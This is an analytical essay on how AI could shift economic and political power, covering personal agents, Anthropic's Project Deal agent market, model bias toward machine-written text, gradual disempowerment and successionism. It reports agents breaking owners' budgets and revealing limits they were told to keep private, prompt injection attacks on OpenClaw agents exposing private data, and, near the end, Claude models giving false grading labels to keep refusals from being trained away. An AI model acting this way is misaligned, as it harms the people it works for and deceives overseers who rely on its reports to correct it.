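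METR's November findings at Anthropic make Narayanan's exception for recursive self-improvement look less remote than it did in July. Even if progress inside a laboratory sped up, hospitals and banks would still need years to reorganise. His framework seems a good guide to most workplaces over the next few years, but it doesn't seem to justify confidence about what people now at school will earn.

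### Richer, but easier to do without

People could become much richer and still lose power. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but in the world he describes, "we would not be missed". Suppose that in an economy like this, machines supply 900 units of computing power and people the equivalent of 100. By his argument, workers could earn at least as much in total as they did before general AI, but if they all went on strike, output would fall by only a tenth. Today, a general strike would soon stop nearly everything, because most machines are useless without people to run and repair them.

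Most of the income would go to whoever owned the computing power. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Either could give people a comfortable life, but would make them dependent on whoever set the payment, with no work to withhold if it were cut. The political effects could be larger than the effects on income.

The comparison with farming has another weakness. Many people who left the land found jobs in factories that couldn't run without them, so they had bargaining power as well as wages. General Motors recognised the car workers' union in 1937 after a 44-day strike shut down much of its production. A company whose machines could run the assembly line alone would have had little reason to negotiate.

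## Handing decisions to personal agents and institutions

Workers lose influence when nobody needs them, because they can gain little by going on strike. People can also lose influence by handing over decisions, and Domingos expected them to hand over many. In 2018 he forecast in Scientific American that "within a decade or so" each person would have a "digital double", an AI companion that makes the choices its owner lacks the time, patience or knowledge to make.

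### The digital double

The double Domingos describes would contain a model of its owner, learned from everything she does near a computer, a phone or a sensor. It would read every book on Amazon and recommend a few. It would haggle with a car dealer's bots, sit first interviews for every suitable job, and go on millions of virtual dates with other people's doubles, so that only promising pairs needed to meet. Domingos thinks delegating to computers in this way gives people "more control, not less", because they could make choices not open to them before.

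Domingos is right that people would have more options. But if the double considers 500 cars and shows its owner three, it has already ruled out 497 before she makes the final choice. This is fine if it used her standards, but she can't easily tell, because she never sees the cars it rejected. Domingos expects the double to improve by asking questions such as whether she enjoyed the date, but her answers would teach it nothing about the people it had ruled out.

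A very wide search also tends to give the top score to someone the double has overrated. Suppose the double scores a million possible partners, and its errors vary as much as the partners' true suitability does. On average, half of the winner's apparent lead over a typical candidate will then be error. She will probably still like him, though less than the double predicted.

The personal agents of 2026 can read a user's email, compare products and fill in forms. They know her mostly from her instructions, saved notes and connected accounts, so they know much less about her than Domingos imagined. A company normally owns the model, runs it on its own computers and can change it without asking her. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, runs on the user's own machine, though people usually connect it to a company's model. Running an agent locally doesn't guarantee privacy. Wang, Li and colleagues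 (2026), in *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, cite a report by the news site 404 Media that attackers manipulated OpenClaw agents on a large scale into exposing private information. The attackers used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent reads. A double that knew its owner better than her best friend does would hold far more private information for attackers to expose.

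Domingos foresaw part of this problem and proposed a "data bank" that would keep each person's model and data, with a first duty to make sure that nobody used the model against that person. He warned against getting the service from a company that makes its money from advertising, and suggested that like-minded people might form a data union. Partial versions exist, but they look after only the data, not the model that makes the choices. Tim Berners-Lee's Solid project lets people keep their data in a store they control, and in 2022 the European Union passed a law with rules for cooperatives that manage their members' data.

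### Sixty-nine people and their agents

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants thought the deals were fair, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

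Anthropic also ran three more versions of the market in parallel, purely for research. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

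The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, while people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If they had chosen by coin toss, 17 or more would have picked Opus about one time in six.

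Instructions to bargain hard had no detectable effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. So the model, which the owners didn't choose, mattered more than their instructions.

Although this was a small pilot among friendly colleagues at the company that makes Claude, it is a good test of Domingos's claim about control. People set the goals and the agents chose the means. The owners could inspect every deal, but they couldn't tell from it what a better agent would have got. Nobody could step in during the trading, although Anthropic says that agents shouldn't work this way in real use. One man's agent guessed his taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, a purchase he would have stopped.

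In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when they simulated larger purchases, including cars and houses, with older models. Their baseline was the strong model DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself. Weaker models paid 1.1 to 2.1 per cent more when they replaced it as the buyer, and got 6.9 to 14.1 per cent less when they replaced it as the seller. These are percentages of the price, and the share of profit lost can be much larger. A dealer whose costs are 80 per cent of the usual price would lose 70 per cent of her profit if her agent accepted 14 per cent less.

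Some agents also broke their owners' limits. The small model Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8 per cent of cases, compared with 1.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had set some budgets below the seller's costs, so the agents should have walked away, but the weaker models often didn't.

Agents for owners with plenty of money tended to accept the first price within the budget, and they won discounts up to nine percentage points smaller than those for owners on tight budgets. Some agents paid more than the list price after the seller's agent asked what they could afford and they answered, although they had been instructed to avoid revealing it. A digital double would know its owner's finances in detail, but this would help the owner only if the double kept that information from the other side.

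Better models make fewer of these blunders, but some people will always have better models than others. Domingos worried about the years before everyone could afford a double, but the two experiments suggest that people with weaker models could be at a disadvantage even after everyone has one.

### A shared taste for machine-written text

Agents may also judge sellers and job applicants differently than people do. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analysed the later published version of the study. Human judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 36 per cent of the time, while the five models in the study chose them between 77 and 95 per cent of the time.

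Two shops might sell equally good products, with one owner writing her own descriptions and the other using GPT-4. At those rates, the first owner would win 64 of 100 human customers, but only between 5 and 23 of 100 customers who left the choice to one of these models. She could start using a model too and lose little by it, but a job applicant who wanted to describe her life in her own words would lose more. Laurito and colleagues warn that such agents could end up discriminating against people in general.

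Żatuchin found no clear evidence that models favour their own writing when judging products. The same five models served as writers and judges, and judges chose their own model's text 78.8 per cent of the time and other models' text 77.5 per cent of the time. To test whether the 1.3-point difference could be due to chance, he recalculated it for all 120 ways of pairing the five judges with the five writers, treating each pair as if they were the same model. The difference was at least as large in 29 of them, so chance could easily explain it.

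Across all three kinds of text, models' extra preference for their own writing was about 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study could have missed a preference of three points, but almost certainly not one of ten. The preference for model-written text in general was far larger. Training on similar text may give models similar preferences in prose, which would explain this result without any loyalty among them.

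The models in this study are now old, and some of them chose largely by position. In one pairing, Llama 3.1 70B picked whichever text came first 92 per cent of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders to allow for this. Current agents may not have the same taste to the same degree, but an owner can't tell from her list of purchases whether hers does.

Agents that serve their owners well can still make everyone worse off. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Rival booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables, while hundreds of people can't get a meal. A diner who switched to a more honest agent would lose her own table without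 fixing the problem. That would take a rule for all the agents, such as a deposit on every booking. People therefore need institutions that act on their behalf as well as personal agents.

### How institutions might come to need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that institutions would keep serving human interests. They describe gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as institutions come to need them less, without any machine seizing power.

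The argument starts with how people influence large institutions now. Some of this influence is explicit, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The rest exists because institutions can't run without people. A firm that treats its staff badly has trouble hiring, and this protects workers even where no law does.

AI could weaken that protection in the economy first. A firm that uses AI instead of employees has no workers to keep content. It still has to please its customers, but most people get most of their spending money from wages. If wages become a small share of total income, firms will increasingly serve whoever receives the rest.

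Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A policy that puts one in ten workers out of a job would cost it 8 per cent of its revenue. If most revenue came from machine-run companies and only 5 per cent from work, the same policy would cost it 0.5 per cent. Ministers might care about people as much as before, but the government would lose almost no revenue by neglecting them.

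Songs, stories and political ideas have also depended on people, spreading only when people found them worth repeating. This was a rough check on ideas that ruined everyone who held them. If models write much of what people read, and other models choose what to show them, an idea can spread because models tend to write and select it. Models' tendency to choose model-written product descriptions is a small example of how this could start.

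Each change makes the others more likely. Wealth buys political influence, governments write the rules of the economy, and culture affects what people think they can demand. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence permanently. This could happen even if the machines do exactly what their owners ask at every step, and each owner has sensible reasons for asking it.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, gave a historical version of the argument in an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks democracy spread because countries with free, educated citizens had stronger economies and armies. He puts the chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent.

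That number is a personal impression, and the history is open to dispute. Governments spend heavily on retired people, who mostly don't work. Duvenaud could answer that pensioners vote and have working children who would object to cuts. Oil revenue provides a rough test, because a government funded by oil needs its citizens' work less. Many such governments give their citizens little say, but Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. Already having the vote may have helped Norwegians, which suggests that people should secure their power before they stop being needed. But Norway isn't a full test, because it still needs its citizens to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

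### Votes, shares and laws

Duvenaud expects people to try to keep humans in charge by voting, and to fail, because any party that won would have to compete with countries that automated faster. He also thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing to do all day, they could protest so effectively that governments would take away their freedom to protest. His interviewer saw a tension here, since people with unlimited time and AI assistants would be stronger activists than ever. Duvenaud replied that governments would crack down because of that strength.

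It might, but governments have also given in to mass protests. Competition between countries also leaves them some freedom to choose. For decades, some have chosen shorter working hours and generous pensions without being conquered by neighbours that worked harder. How much of that freedom would remain depends on how large an advantage full automation gives, particularly in war, and nobody knows that yet.

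A better objection is that if people own all the machines, the profits go to people. Duvenaud admitted having no "slam-dunk story" against this. He pointed to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings also once owned nearly everything and ended up as figureheads.

These examples are more comforting than he intends. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations after they lost political power, and most people would gladly accept such a decline. But most people have no estate to begin with, and other people's shares in the machines don't protect someone who has none.

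Duvenaud expects the most dangerous period to come much later, after the machine economy has doubled many times and land or energy has become scarce. An acre that supports one family might then be able to support millions of digital minds instead, and officials might come to see the family as a selfish waste of space. This scenario is very speculative. People would first have to lose control of the government, and whoever ran it would then have to value those minds above the family.

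Law might prevent that, just as it protects a child's trust fund even though the child contributes nothing to the economy. Machine-run companies would also need reliable property rights to deal with one another, and abolishing those rights only for humans could be awkward. But governments already take people's land for roads and pay compensation that the owner doesn't set. Property law is only as dependable as the legislatures and courts behind it, and those might also drift away from human interests.

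A good personal agent could help its owner by reading every bill before parliament, warning her about the clauses that would hurt her, and finding others who object. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have agents capable of organising an effective protest. Even if they did, the office market suggests that people with weaker agents may lose out without knowing it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still needed for a large part of the work, they would keep much of their leverage. But the scenarios don't require progress to continue until machines can do all the work, because people's leverage shrinks along with their share of it.

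### Whether people could take a decision back

In this scenario no machine has overruled anybody, so it is hard to say what dominance would mean. One test is whether people could go back to making a decision themselves if they wanted to. This is more useful than counting the decisions machines make, since thermostats already make millions a day.

Airline pilots leave most of a flight to the autopilot and can take over when they choose, provided they keep practising. Trivedi and colleagues describe how doctors might lose the ability to take over from an AI system. Junior radiologists learn to read scans with the system's annotations in front of them, while senior ones lose their skill through disuse. The doctors confirm the system's suggestions, and the system learns from their confirmations. The hospital would still have the right to overrule the system, but might have nobody skilled enough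 to do it well.

By this test, the employees in Anthropic's market kept control because they could refuse to take part again. A country would lose control if its officials could no longer collect taxes or run courts without an AI system they didn't understand. Domingos could still be right that no dominant race of machines will arise, since the machines in that country might have no wishes of their own, but its citizens would be unable to change how it was run.

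### Handing over on purpose

Some people think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for machines to take humanity's place, a view called successionism. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He later wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute.

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, has argued in talks and interviews that succession from humans to AI is inevitable. In his view, no single body runs the world or could get everyone to agree on how to run it. He expects that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton suggests that people could be proud of the result, as parents are of their children.

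Sutton's last premise is close to the second species argument, so he and Stuart Russell disagree less about where things are heading than about whether it would be bad. But Sutton's first premise doesn't make the outcome inevitable. Countries agree on very little, yet they have kept the number of nuclear powers below ten, and Aguirre's proposal to control specialised chips relies on the same kind of limited agreement.

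Dan Faggella, a writer and podcast host, goes further and considers the handover a duty. He wants people to create a "worthy successor", a being so capable and morally valuable that they would prefer it to decide the future. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) explains Faggella's view that humanity should create a superior species and then step aside for the sake of what he calls "potentia", roughly the spark of life.

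Shapiro used to believe that AI would be humanity's successor. He still expects machines to surpass people at nearly everything that matters, but he questions why the less capable species should have to leave. Greater ability doesn't give anyone a right to take over the cosmos. Moravec's comparison of machines to children has the same weakness, because although children normally outlive their parents, few people think that grandparents should step aside once they stop contributing.

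Shapiro also argues that replacement is unlikely because nobody can make money from it. This is less convincing, since gradual disempowerment requires only that many investors each want a cheaper way to run a company, even if none of them wants to replace humanity. He considers this possibility and says he isn't convinced, but his main reason is that people might prefer to use superintelligence to perfect their human form.

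Duvenaud has a better reply to the successionists. He accepts that beings more deserving than us are possible in principle, but thinks it would be very surprising if the best future for them required everyone alive now to die or have a terrible time. He would keep people in charge and let them decide later what to create. He also doubts that a handover would produce worthy successors, because competition favours whatever grows fastest, and such beings might care about nothing but growth, which successionists have as much reason as anyone to avoid.

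Critics also disagree about who counts as a successionist. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a Vox definition of successionists as people who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if people went extinct. Torres thinks the word is too narrow because it leaves out the many people in Silicon Valley who reject a takeover by separate machines but hope to become "posthuman" by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, has said that people need to merge with machines to survive. Torres argues that ordinary humans would die out in this future too, because posthumans would find them useless and in the way.

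The distinction between being replaced by machines and turning into them is useful, and reporters who write only about successionism may miss it. But Torres concedes that someone can want posthumans to exist without wanting the rest of us to disappear. Calling such people "pro-extinctionist" attributes to them a view they may reject. They may be naive about the danger, but that doesn't mean they want it. Domingos belongs to neither group. He doubts that uploading a mind is feasible, and expects people to keep their "squishy, carbon-based selves" as long as they can.

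### The people who control the machines

In late November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post reported by Common Dreams that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and wanted technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment". He thought such technology was possible, but only if the whole industry left the "default path".

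The statement matters because Wang runs one of the laboratories on that path, but it commits him to very little. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang didn't offer to slow or stop Meta's own work, or ask the government to intervene. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiates an international agreement with China. He suspects that industry leaders avoid this conclusion because it would take power from them. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent systems and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI until federal safety rules exist.

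Other critics thought Wang was worried about the wrong danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence is coming and wrote, "The risk isn’t the software. It’s the technofascists." Her forecast seems hard to defend after the events of 2026, but her warning about technofascists doesn't depend on it. Governments and companies can already use AI to conduct mass surveillance, manipulate opinion and monitor employees. Domingos wrote in 2018 that the central worry is human misuse, and that authoritarian governments could use these systems to watch and restrain people "like never before".

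He was probably right that this is the nearer danger. A machine takeover requires machines that have goals in conflict with ours and can act on them, and people who fail to stop them. A ruler who already wants more power needs only machines that obey. Until now, rulers have needed thousands of people to obey them, and sometimes those people have refused. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Machines that did the work of soldiers, censors and tax inspectors would remove that check. This would be a form of gradual disempowerment in which a particular person gains the power that everyone else loses.

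The remedies for the two dangers partly conflict. An AI system that always obeys its owner can't take over for itself, but it would carry out a dictator's orders. A system that sometimes refuses, as Claude did when told to help with mass surveillance, could do what the soldiers in Moscow did. But when Claude models grading such refusals learned that accurate labels would train the refusals away, they gave false labels, so a system with principles may deceive the people responsible for it. Open refusal is safer than secret resistance because people can see it and argue about it. Someone must still decide which orders a system should refuse, and at present it is mostly the companies that train the models who do.

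Personal agents would give those companies another kind of power. If a hundred million people let agents built on one company's model choose their news, purchases and job applications, a slight change to that model could shift many of those choices in the same direction. Each person would see only her own results, so checking them would be unlikely to reveal a change the company wanted to hide. Domingos's data bank was meant to prevent this kind of abuse, but it would need outsiders who could inspect the model and compare what it does for many people.
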